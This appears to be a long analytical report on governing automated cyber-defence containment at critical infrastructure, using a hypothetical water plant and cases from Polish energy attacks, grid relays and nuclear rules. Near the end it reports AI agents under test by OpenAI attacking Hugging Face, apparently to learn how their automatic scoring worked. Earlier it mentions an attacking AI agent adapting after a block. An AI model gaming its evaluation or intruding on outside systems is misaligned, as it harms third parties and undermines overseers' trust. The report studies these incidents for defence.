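A technically reversible action can still do lasting harm. According to trackr.live, staff can undo a mistaken isolation, but the user may first be unable to reach anyone for 90 minutes. At the water plant, reconnecting the workstation doesn't restore the 90 minutes the engineer could have used to correct the chlorine dose.

Resetting equipment is harder to reverse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. The attackers switched controllers to stop mode and locked them with passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and the treatment of process water. The operators restored the factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. This kept the outage short and the heat on, but it erased the controllers'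 logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

The operators began the recovery at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could have attacked the restored controllers again. Staff should therefore cut off the attackers' route in, if they know it, before a reset. They should also copy the logs before the reset when the process can wait.

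Keeping records on separate machines makes this choice easier. CERT Polska reconstructed the attack largely from network traffic logs and the mobile operator's records, which survived the resets. It recommends central logging for the devices that connect a plant to a mobile network.

### When the time limit runs out

A time limit prevents a false alarm from keeping a machine offline indefinitely, but it can also let an attacker regain access. Suppose nobody at the water plant responds for 7 hours and 21 minutes, as happened at DIVD. A 30-minute isolation that starts at 02:40 would end at 03:10, and the intruder would then have almost seven hours to reach the controllers.

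If keeping the workstation isolated until morning costs another $20,000, automatic release is cheaper only when the probability of an attack is below 0.2 per cent, the same threshold that applied to isolating it. The plant should therefore keep the workstation isolated until a person has checked it. Automatic release makes more sense for a controller that is needed to keep the water safe. Even then, the software could replace the full isolation with a narrower block instead of removing every restriction.

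An action shouldn't end just because the alerts have stopped. An isolated workstation can't contact unfamiliar controllers, so its score may fall only because it is isolated. Ending the isolation should require evidence from the machine itself, such as a check of its running programs.

Other software can also undo a containment by accident. Microsoft warns that a script that regularly makes sure all employees' accounts are active could switch an attacker's account back on. A water company can check for this by disabling a test account and seeing whether it stays disabled overnight.

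A human reviewer can also restore an attacker's access by mistake. At the smaller Polish plant, contractors were doing maintenance when the turbine stopped, and the operators first blamed a contractor's error, according to The Record. CERT Polska investigated the event as a possible attack only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Before reconnecting the workstation, the water plant's operator should therefore ask the engineer about the specific connections, not just whether he is at work.

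### Warning the intruder

An intruder whose connections suddenly slow down may realise he has been detected, and can then switch to another account or do the damage immediately. The Polish attackers prepared a new wiper after the first one failed, and the AI agent in CrowdStrike's Argentine case changed tactics within 29 seconds of a block.

Recording more traffic without interfering doesn't alert the intruder and may reveal which other machines they control. It suits an early scan of the office network, when the next harmful step is probably still some way off. Recording alone is too risky at 02:40, when the workstation is already connecting to controllers.

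The alternative is to contain everything the attacker is known to control at once. Microsoft argues that isolating only the device or only the user leaves gaps, and recommends isolating both. In a case described by Microsoft (2026), the first alerts came while an attacker was exploring the network. On the second day, the software contained five compromised accounts together, which blocked the attacker from moving to other machines and led to thousands of refused logins. This slowed the attacker, but the attack continued and the software had to take further action.

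An attacker can also do more harm by misusing a stronger first action. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new function against a company's own user accounts.

### Damage in a single step

A staged response assumes that the attack takes long enough for the first action to interrupt it. At the smaller Polish plant, a stop command was enough to halt a controller. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* points out that the attackers didn't have to exploit a vulnerability, because they could send ordinary commands over the plant's network. Limiting the number of connections hardly helps against this kind of attack, because the attacker needs only one connection.

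But the attackers had spent more than a week preparing. They gained access to the plant's network on 18 December, scanned it on 21 December and connected to three Siemens controllers on 25 December, four days before the attack. They also tried to log in at some of the wind and solar farms that day. Any of these events could have triggered a first action, with days left to explain and review it.

For the last step, the protection must already be in place. Some of the controllers at the wind and solar farms could check the digital signature of new software before accepting it, but none had the feature switched on. Switching it on might not have been enough, because attackers could bypass the check through a vulnerability that was only fixed in a later version.

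There is better evidence for changing default passwords. The attackers damaged operator computers that still had the default password but failed to get into those with a different one. The attack on the substations seems to have been partly automated. It worked through the devices in order of network address, and when it failed on one, it did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network. A single well-protected controller may therefore have protected others, though a more careful attacker would have skipped it and continued.

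At the water plant, a cap of ten connections a minute would still let the intruder upload a new program to a controller. The first action there has to block uploads or isolate the workstation as soon as it contacts unfamiliar controllers.

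## Approving the response rules in advance

Software can block program uploads at 02:40 without waiting for approval only if someone has already authorised it to do so. In advance approval, people authorise a class of automated actions, with conditions and limits, before any incident. The people in charge still get an explanation before the software acts, but it justifies the rule rather than the response to a particular alert. Because no attack is under way, they can spend weeks reviewing the explanation, run tests and consult colleagues who would be unavailable at 02:40. Engineers have protected physical equipment this way for decades.

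### Relays and shutdown systems

An overcurrent relay, one of the simplest protective relays, opens a circuit breaker when too much current flows for too long. On a widely used international curve called "standard inverse", the delay in seconds is

t = M × 0.14 / [(I / I₀)^0.02 − 1].

I is the measured current, I₀ is the level at which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier that an engineer sets. If M is 0.1, the relay waits 1.0 second at twice I₀ and 0.3 seconds at ten times I₀. A backup relay closer to the power source might have the same I₀ and an M of 0.2. It would wait 0.6 seconds at ten times I₀, so the breaker nearer the fault would have time to clear it first. The engineer can check these delays on paper before anyone switches the line on.

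A checked rule can still be wrong. The relay in Ohio that responded to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit in 2003 was following its settings. NERC, the North American standards body, later adopted a standard under which owners typically set such relays not to operate at loads up to 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating. That correction applied to relays across the continent, whereas an operator who learns from one bad approval improves only their own later decisions.

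Refineries and chemical plants use safety shutdown systems, which bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers often specify them in a cause-and-effect table, where each row is a cause and a cross marks each action it triggers. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires an assessment before the hazard is present and an analysis of any later change. The water plant could write its cyber rules in the same format:

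| Cause | Stop dosing | Block program uploads | Isolate the workstation | Call the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine above the limit on two of three sensors | X | | | X |
| Program upload without a work order | | X | | X |
| More than five unfamiliar controllers contacted after a login outside normal hours | | X | X | X |
| Controller's program differs from the stored copy | | X | X | X |

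A chemist, an operator and a security analyst could check this table together without reading any code. They might notice that an engineer called out at night to fix a dosing fault would have no work order, so the second rule would block his repair. They could then correct the problem before it delayed a real repair, by letting the control room issue him a code by phone.

The cyber rows need more caution than the chlorine row. A chlorine sensor measures the danger directly, and three separate sensors rarely fail together. Contact with unfamiliar controllers only suggests an intruder, and an intruder can forge some of the evidence. That is a good reason to let the chlorine reading stop the dosing automatically but let the network alerts trigger only milder actions.

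Attackers must also be unable to change the approved rules. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. The plant shut down safely after the malware caused an error, but the attackers could have disabled the protection.

### Remedial action schemes

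A remedial action scheme protects a whole section of a power grid. For example, a large power station may send its output over two lines, neither of which can carry all of it alone. If one line fails, the scheme cuts the station's output before the other overloads. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a copy of standard PRC-012-2, sets out who must examine such a scheme and when. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard in its order *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

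| Occasion | Who acts | What they do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use or a functional change | Reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area | Reviews the design; the owner must resolve any problems and obtain approval | Four months for the review, or an agreed schedule |
| After each operation, or a failure to operate | Owner | Takes part in an analysis of what happened | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
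| After someone finds a deficiency | Owner | Helps develop and submits a corrective plan, then carries it out | Six months to submit the plan |
| During service | Planning coordinator | Evaluates the scheme again | At least every five years |
| During service | Owner | Takes part in a functional test | At least every six years, or twelve for schemes with limited impact |

After a scheme operates, the analysis has to establish whether the conditions justified triggering it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects. NERC gives the initial review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than others to have a stake in the scheme.

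The review's test for mistaken operation would be especially useful for automatic containment. Unless a scheme has limited impact, its owner must show that if any single faulty component triggered it by mistake, the grid would stay stable and no chain of outages would follow. The water plant could apply the same test to its own rules. Its reviewers would assume that the software isolates the workstation at the worst moment, perhaps while the engineer is correcting a chlorine dose, and ask whether the water would stay safe. If it wouldn't, the plant needs a second way to control the dosing before it approves the rule.

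The deadlines suit cyberattacks less well. An owner could take 120 days to find a deficiency and another six months to submit a plan, about ten months in all. Unlike storms, attackers can study how the scheme responded, and they can adapt the same day, as they did in Poland.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators ask designers to assume that nobody will act for an initial period after a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, puts this period at about 30 minutes. For faults that develop faster, safety systems should start automatically and need no human action during that time. The guide cites the same figure from the western European regulators' association, as well as guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for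 actions elsewhere in the plant.

The 30 minutes are a design principle, not a measurement of how fast operators work. ONR bases them on the premise that mistakes are most likely just after a fault begins, when staff are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. In ONR's guide, the 30 minutes start when the operator is alerted, while the European association counts them from the initiating event. A 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps the 30 minutes but counts them from the fault.

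American nuclear practice has moved towards timing individual tasks. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1984 standard set simple timing requirements for deciding whether an operator or an automatic system should act. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time needed for particular manual actions.

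The British rule lets operators act early to start a safety system before it starts automatically, or to restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. ONR accepts that a shorter time may be reasonable for a simple task, such as a crane driver stopping a crane.

To apply the rule, the water plant would have to check whether the town would be safe until 03:10 if nobody did anything. A plant without a night shift would have to check this for the whole night. But the water plant shouldn't copy the ban on switching off the protection. Its operator has to be able to reconnect the workstation, because a network alert is much less reliable than a reactor's pressure reading.

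### Moving authority to design time

In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) propose a similar approach to governing AI in cyber defence. They describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system must act faster than people can judge and authorise the action. For example, a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. They argue that in such cases people exercise their authority when they design the system and set its limits, rather than when it acts.

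Their main concern is agentic AI, which they distinguish from ordinary automation. Ordinary automation carries out a response that somebody chose beforehand, while an agentic system selects one of several permitted responses to suit the situation. They acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual and propose four principles for it:

- The software acts only within an "autonomy envelope", a document listing what it may do, which equipment it may never alter, how long its actions may last and what happens if its sensors fail or its confidence drops.
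- It asks for authorisation or switches to reduced powers if it passes a time limit, if its confidence is too low, or if the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high.
- It keeps protected records, including the versions of the model and the policy, so that outsiders can reconstruct its decisions.
- Operators of connected systems agree on common standards and notify one another when an automated action may affect a neighbour.

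An example that illustrates the principles is a substation where the software detects what look like malicious commands to the protective relays. Within milliseconds, the software isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It must have a person's authorisation to change the relays' logic or operate physical switches.

Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is stylised, so it isn't evidence that such a system would work or that isolating the network would be harmless. The millisecond timescale also needs support. Relays do have to act that fast, but Microsoft's software took about two minutes at QNET, mostly to assess the evidence. If a substation's detector needs a minute to recognise an attack, deciding on the response in milliseconds saves little time.

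The division between network and relays is sensible because a wrong relay setting can black out an area or leave a fault on the line. But isolating a network can also have physical effects. At the Hatch nuclear plant, missing data alone caused the reactor to shut down. The reviewers should therefore classify each action by how it could affect the physical process, even if it directly changes only the network.

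Yazdinejad and colleagues overstate how much existing rules depend on a person at the moment of action. For years, PRC-012-2 has required approval before use and analysis afterwards. Agentic systems also choose among responses, which makes approval harder because reviewers must accept every combination the response rules allow. Response rules that let software isolate any one of 20 pumping stations also let it isolate all 20 in the same minute, unless they cap the number.

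The second principle needs more work before an operator could use it. It sets a single confidence threshold, but the water plant would need a separate one for each action, because stopping the process makes sense only at a much higher probability of an attack than isolating the workstation does. The paper also lists decoys both as an action an envelope may permit and as one that requires escalation, so an operator would have to decide which applies.

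### Limits around a learned policy

A relay's rule fits on one line, but a policy, the part of the software that selects an action, may be a neural network trained on millions of simulated attacks. Reviewers can't read such a network as they would a cause-and-effect table, so it's less clear what they would be approving.

Reviewers can approve fixed limits around a learned policy, so that they have to understand only the program that enforces those limits. The policy proposes an action, and this small, separate program checks it against a list of conditions and substitutes a permitted action if the proposed one is forbidden. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues called such a filter a "shield" in 2018 and showed how to derive one from a formal statement of what the system must never do.

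Suppose the water plant's shield allows at most three isolations of the workstation a night. At $20,000 each, the worst night of false alarms would cost $60,000. But isolating the workstation while the engineer is correcting a dosing fault could cost $2 million, so the shield should also require a person's consent whenever engineering work is under way. This condition works only if the shield can detect such work, for instance from the control room's log.

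A shield limits the harm the policy can do but doesn't make the policy useful. A policy that never isolated anything would comply with every limit but let every intruder through. The reviewers therefore also need evidence that the policy makes good choices within the limits.

### Turning a policy into something readable

One way to get that evidence is to convert the policy into a decision tree. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published a method called VIPER, which records a trained neural network's actions in many situations and fits a tree to them. The tree then acts by itself, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reaches. VIPER adds these examples to the training data and refits the tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Without this second round, an early mistake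 could lead the tree into situations missing from its training data.

The tests used simple control problems such as the video game Pong, not cyber defence, but they showed that a policy in the form of a readable tree can be checked automatically for failures. In a simplified version of Pong, the check found a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. Ordinary test games might never have started from that position. Making the paddle slightly longer solved the problem.

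In cyber defence, Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler studied an even simpler kind of policy in 2022. Their defender can take a limited number of protective actions and must decide when to take each one. They showed that, under their assumptions, the best policy is to take each action once the probability of an intrusion exceeds that action's threshold. Software learned the thresholds in a simulation and then defended an emulated company network. It did better than the other learning algorithms they tried.

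A manager can understand the rule "block access when the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.8" without training, but the probability comes from a statistical model that is harder for her to check. If that model is badly calibrated, the rule will trigger at the wrong time.

Nicholas Potteiger and colleagues (2024) built cyber defenders from behaviour trees, which resemble flow charts that the software runs through repeatedly to select its next task. Some parts of the trees are learned components. In simulations, the defender reduced threats and remained effective against attackers who adapted. Someone reading the tree could tell that the software was about to restore a machine, but not necessarily why it had chosen that machine.

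Approval depends on reviewers being able to find a dangerous rule by reading the policy, but neither experiment measured this. A larger policy would probably make it much harder. A decision tree with a depth of four has at most 16 endings, and a committee could discuss all of them in an afternoon. A tree with a depth of 20, like the one in Tolay's speed tests, could have more than a million. Software can still search a large tree for forbidden actions, but people have to specify those actions first.

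The reviewers have approved the actual rule only if the tree itself controls the response in the plant. If the neural network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the approval doesn't cover the cases where the two disagree. Those cases could include most of the rarest attacks, as with the rules that Sheikhi and colleagues extracted from their detector.

### Replicas and trial runs

Tests on a replica show how a policy behaves without putting the real plant at risk. Le and Stadler did this with their two simulated water tanks. The results apply only to conditions like those in the test, and small differences can change how a policy behaves.

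Melody Wolk and colleagues showed this in *Beyond CAGE* (2022), using a public competition in which software defends a simulated network. Their best defender came second. When they changed the network, all of their defenders did worse, by an amount that depended on the change. They also tested the defenders against a new attack strategy, and performance fell when the new attacker was less efficient than the ones used in training.

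If a policy makes no serious mistakes in n independent trials, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the policy wrongly stops the process in fewer than one case in 1,000, the plant would need about 3,000 trials with no wrong stops. A simulator can run that many overnight, but a replica with real controllers might take months.

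After testing on the replica, the plant can connect the software to its live network without giving it authority to act. The software records what it would have done, and staff compare this with what was happening at the time. This is the best way to discover the plant's own oddities, such as a backup job that contacts every controller on the first Sunday of the month. By the same formula, 90 nights without a wrong isolation would still be compatible with a rate of about one wrong isolation a month.

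A trial run like this provides little evidence about missed attacks, because the plant may not be attacked during those 90 nights. It also can't show what would have happened if the software had acted. If the software proposes isolating the workstation at 02:40 and nobody does it, the traffic at 02:45 is different from what it would have been after a real isolation. Cautious plant managers would therefore give the software authority in steps, starting with traffic limits on office computers.

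### Approving an updated model

An approval covers the version that people reviewed. NERC requires a new review when a remedial action scheme is changed to monitor different conditions, take different actions or use new logic, but not for a simple change to a setting. For example, an owner may lower the trigger from 500 to 450 megawatts without another review.

This distinction is harder to apply to learned detectors. Unlike a megawatt, a score of 0.9 may mean something different after the model is retrained. The software could then start isolating machines it used to leave alone, even though the response table hasn't changed. Retraining is therefore closer to changing the logic than to changing a setting, even if the vendor delivers it as a routine update.

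Repeating the full review for every model update would be impractical. If a vendor updates its model every month and the review takes four months, the plant will always run an old version, which may miss new attacks. It is better to review the limits slowly and the model that works within them quickly. Staff could test each new model on a fixed set of recorded attacks and ordinary nights, and examine every case where it acted differently from the old one. The new model could then run for a few days without authority to act, while the old model still controlled the response. The McAfee update of 2010 also gives a plant with several sites good reason to install the new model at one of them first.

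Software that keeps learning while it runs is harder to approve. Yazdinejad and colleagues include learning from outcomes in the normal cycle of agentic defence, but a system that changes after every incident soon differs from the one people reviewed. An attacker might also teach it to tolerate malicious activity. Under ONR's much stricter draft principles for nuclear safety systems, nobody should be able to alter the logic or data except through secured maintenance provisions under strict control. For the water plant, the simplest solution is to let the software collect new examples but retrain it only between reviews.

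### Attacks that nobody foresaw

The main objection to advance approval is that people can only approve responses to situations they have imagined. A new kind of attack might trigger no rule, or trigger one that makes things worse.

Rules approved in advance can cover some unfamiliar attacks if they are written about effects instead of methods. An overcurrent relay works whether a fallen tree or a saboteur caused the short circuit. In Poland, the rule against changing decoy files stopped a wiper that the antivirus software didn't recognise. A rule that blocks every program upload without a code from the control room would stop an intruder whose method nobody had seen before.

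Such rules fail when the harmful act looks like normal work. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers halted controllers with the same stop commands that engineers use. The water plant could require a code for those commands too, but each extra code slows repairs, and staff who find the codes a nuisance will look for ways around them.

The plant also needs a default for alerts that match no rule. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest reducing the automated system's powers and calling a person. That works during the day, but at night it could leave an intruder free to act because the attack is unfamiliar. An attacker might also create confusion on purpose to weaken the automatic response. A better default for the water plant would be to block program uploads until somebody answers, which would cause little disruption on most nights.

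Waiting for a person to accept an explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The detector has not encountered the new attack before, so its explanation may be misleading, and the operator has to judge it when, according to ONR, mistakes are most likely. People can still recognise things that no rule covers, such as a login to the account of an engineer they know is on holiday.

Advance approval can give people more time for those cases. In the earlier example, the average alert waited 27 minutes when the reviewer received 18 an hour. If approved rules handled a third of the alerts, the average wait would fall to 4.5 minutes.

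The plant can also change in ways the reviewers didn't foresee. Suppose they approved isolating the workstation because a second screen shows the chlorine level, and a year later somebody removes that screen during a renovation. The reason for approving the rule is then gone. The approval should therefore list the conditions it depends on, and lapse when one of them no longer holds. NERC allows up to five years between evaluations of a remedial action scheme, which would be far too long to wait before noticing the missing screen.

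## Explaining after the action

A rule that the water plant's managers approved carefully can still lead to the wrong action on a particular night. An after-action explanation can show them why. It uses none of the time budget, because the workstation is already offline when anyone reads it. But the software has to save the details needed for the explanation as it acts, because by morning the connections have ended and the vendor may have updated the detector.

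### What the software has to record

An investigator needs enough data to run the same decision again. This invented record covers the isolation at 02:40:

| Item | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 11 unfamiliar controllers in four minutes; login outside normal hours; 14 new connections a minute; copy of the raw connection records | Checking that the software counted correctly |
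| Model | Detector version 4.2, with digital fingerprints of the model file and the code that computes its features | Loading exactly the same software |
| Score and threshold | 0.94; alert above 0.70 | Seeing how close the case was |
| Rule | Response table version 7, row 3: after an alert with more than five unfamiliar controllers and a login outside normal hours, block uploads, isolate the workstation and call the operator | Separating the rule's effect from the detector's |
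| Alternatives | Blocking uploads alone: permitted, but row 3 also requires isolation. Stopping the process: forbidden without the operator | Seeing whether a milder action was available |
| Plant state | Second chlorine display working; no engineering work in the control-room log; no earlier isolations that night | Checking the conditions for approval |
| Times | Last input 02:40:05.0; score 02:40:05.3; order 02:40:05.4; switch confirms isolation 02:40:07.1 | Putting events in order |
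| Authority | The plant manager approved row 3 on 4 March | Knowing who must justify the rule |
| Review | At 02:52 the operator phoned the engineer and reconnected the workstation | Knowing how long the isolation lasted and why it ended |

The entry on alternatives should list only the options the program checked at the time. If a language model writes a paragraph the next day on why stopping the process would have been excessive, that is commentary and doesn't belong in the record.

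Recorded times are useful only if the clocks agree. If the workstation's clock runs five minutes fast, an upload at 02:38 will appear to happen at 02:43, and the investigator may conclude that the isolation failed. After the 2003 blackout in North America, investigators struggled to put events in order because many recorders' clocks disagreed. NERC now requires recorders at important substations to stay within 2 milliseconds of universal time.

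The plant also has to protect the record from the intruder. One method is to give each record a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change. Altering an old record therefore makes every later fingerprint wrong. An intruder who controls the log server could recompute all of them, so the server should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every few minutes. Copies of the records should also leave the control network over a one-way data link. None of this helps if the intruder already controls the software that writes the records, because the false entries will have valid fingerprints.

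Records of the nights when the software took no action are also useful, because without them nobody can tell how often a stricter rule would have isolated a healthy machine. If the detector scores 20 machines a minute and each record takes a kilobyte, a year's records take up about 10.5 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The raw traffic takes much more space, so the plant might keep it only for alerts and a random sample of quiet periods.

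### Replaying the decision

Suppose the isolation was a mistake. The engineer was at the plant fixing a dosing fault, and nobody had entered the job in the control-room log. An investigator first loads detector version 4.2 on a separate computer and recomputes the features from the raw connection records. If this doesn't reproduce the score of 0.94, the record is incomplete or the software isn't the version that ran that night, and further tests would prove little.

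If the score matches, the investigator changes one input at a time and runs the detector and the rule again. The results might be:

| Change | Score | What the software would have done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | Isolated the workstation |
| Connection rate halved | 0.88 | Isolated the workstation |
| Five unfamiliar controllers instead of 11 | 0.81 | Raised an alert without isolating |
| Login within normal hours | 0.49 | Nothing |
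| Engineering work entered in the log | 0.94 | Asked for a person's consent before isolating |

The mistake in the last row is the easiest to correct. The plant could require the control room to open a log entry whenever it calls an engineer out. Retraining the detector wouldn't fix the missing entry, because the detector gives the same score whether or not the log is complete.

The investigator has to choose the changes carefully. A machine that contacts five controllers instead of eleven would usually open fewer connections too, so changing only the controller count may create a case that never occurs in the plant, and detectors can behave oddly on such cases. A safer test is to remove six controllers from the raw connection records and have the software recompute all the features.

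Replay also can't show what would have happened in the plant. It shows that the software would have requested the operator's consent if the log had been complete, but not whether the operator would have agreed. If the login had been an intruder's, replay couldn't show whether the intruder would have reached the pumps.

Before changing a rule, staff can run the new version on the past year's stored records. Requiring ten unfamiliar controllers instead of six might have prevented four false isolations but missed two of the intrusions the plant staged as exercises. Managers who had just dealt with a false isolation might otherwise adopt the looser rule without noticing the intrusions it misses.

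### Language-model agents and models that keep learning

Unlike a decision tree, a language model may give different scores for the same input. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same question 1,000 times, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in the calculation. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

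An agent, a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools, is even harder to replay. Suppose an agent looked up the workstation's recent logins, searched the work orders and then isolated the machine. To replay this, the investigator needs the full text the model received, its settings and every result the tools returned, because the same search may return something different a week later. If the investigator changes an input, the agent may run a search that it didn't run that night, and the record will have no result for it.

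Replays only let the investigator estimate how likely the agent was to isolate the workstation. If it does so in 92 of 100 replays with the original input and in 31 of 100 with a login in normal hours, the login time probably mattered, but nobody can be certain that it was decisive in the original case. The test may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the model. A plant that uses a hosted model should require the vendor to keep old versions available for as long as the plant keeps its records.

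A detector that keeps learning may have changed within a minute after the isolation. To rebuild the version that acted, the plant would need a copy saved before the event and every training example the detector used between that save and the event, in order. Retraining only between reviews avoids this problem too.

### Explaining the decision and explaining the incident

The record helps explain why the software isolated the workstation, but not who logged in, how they got the password or what they did to the controllers. An explanation of the model's decision can be complete without an explanation of the incident, and vice versa. The software may have isolated the workstation for a sound reason even if the engineer was the one using it. CERT Polska could explain much of the attacks on the Polish energy sites without analysing any detector's score.

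An incident usually takes much longer to explain. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This was not an attack on critical infrastructure, so only its timing is relevant here. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai). Most of the later dates come from OpenAI's report, as described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

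| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stops the attack | 13 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible | 16 July | 3 |
| An internal alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity | 19 July | 6 |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 20 July | 7 |
| OpenAI says so publicly | 21 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 27 July | 14 |
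| OpenAI and two independent research groups publish full reports | 26 August | 44 |

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on 11 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July or later.

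Hugging Face stopped the attack a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. By then it had also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Neither step required a full explanation of the incident. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, and it recommends that organisations have a suitable model ready on their own computers before an incident.

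The first explanation also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested that the agents were looking for the solutions to a test. Five weeks later, the independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The groups had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. A company that publishes an explanation after a week should therefore expect to revise it, and should keep the records others would need to revise it too.

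### Reporting and logging duties

Most legal duties after an attack concern the incident, and the first deadlines come long before a full explanation is likely to be ready.

| Duty | Deadline | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; notification within 72 hours; final report within a month of the notification | Applies through national law |
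| NERC's CIP-008, reportable incidents on the North American grid | Within one hour of the company's determination that the incident is reportable | In force |
| CIRCIA, the US reporting law for critical infrastructure | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred; within 24 hours of paying a ransom | Not yet in force |
| AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | Keep for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
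| AI Act, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure by a high-risk system | Provider reports within two days of becoming aware | In practice, once the system counts as high-risk |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but its deadlines don't apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations. These would include water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. The proposal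 also requires organisations to keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), but the final rule could differ.

If Hugging Face had been under a 72-hour deadline from 13 July, its report would have been due four days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. The proposed US rule addresses such gaps by requiring supplementary reports when new information emerges. Under NIS2, the final report is due within a month and must describe the incident in detail, including its likely root cause. Hugging Face's technical timeline would have been ready by then, but the independent account of the agents' goals would have come too late to include.

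Operators may not have to report a false containment. National Law Review describes the American rule as covering events that jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", and a water plant's own software acts with the plant's authority. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so a false containment that left a town without water could count. If American plants report only attacks, the government will collect much better data on missed intrusions than on false containments.

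The AI Act's logging duty is closer to the decision record, but it is vague. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act lists specific items, such as the input data that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. At a water plant, a log entry with an alert and a score might satisfy the duty but be useless for replay. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since some intruders stay hidden for over a year. Most tools used only for security fall outside the high-risk list, so the plant may have no duty under the Act to log the workstation's isolation.

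After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should help investigators by preventing a vendor from quietly replacing the version of the detector that was running at the time. The Act's right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost its water could not use it.

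### Who answers for an automated action

Several people contributed to the mistaken isolation at the water plant. The manager approved a rule that relied on the control-room log, somebody failed to record the repair there, and the vendor supplied a detector that gave ordinary night work a score of 0.94. The record prevents them from all blaming "the system", but it doesn't show how much blame each deserves.

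Without such a record, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the operator had confirmed the isolation at 02:41, he might take the blame for a decision he had 30 seconds to check. The record should therefore include what he saw on the screen and how long he had to respond.

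Records also matter for compensation. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a resident fell ill because containment software stopped chemical dosing at a water plant, she could ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer didn't comply, the court would presume that the software was defective. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep records that could clear them. The directive doesn't cover the water company's own business losses, so whether the company can recover them depends on its contract with the vendor.

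### Whether reviews prevent the next mistake

An explanation given after a wrong action can reduce the harm if it arrives while somebody can still reverse the action, which at the water plant means within minutes. After that, it is useful mainly for compensating people and changing the rule. Even a perfect explanation of the 02:40 isolation won't prevent another one if the plant's managers can't change settings fixed by a vendor.

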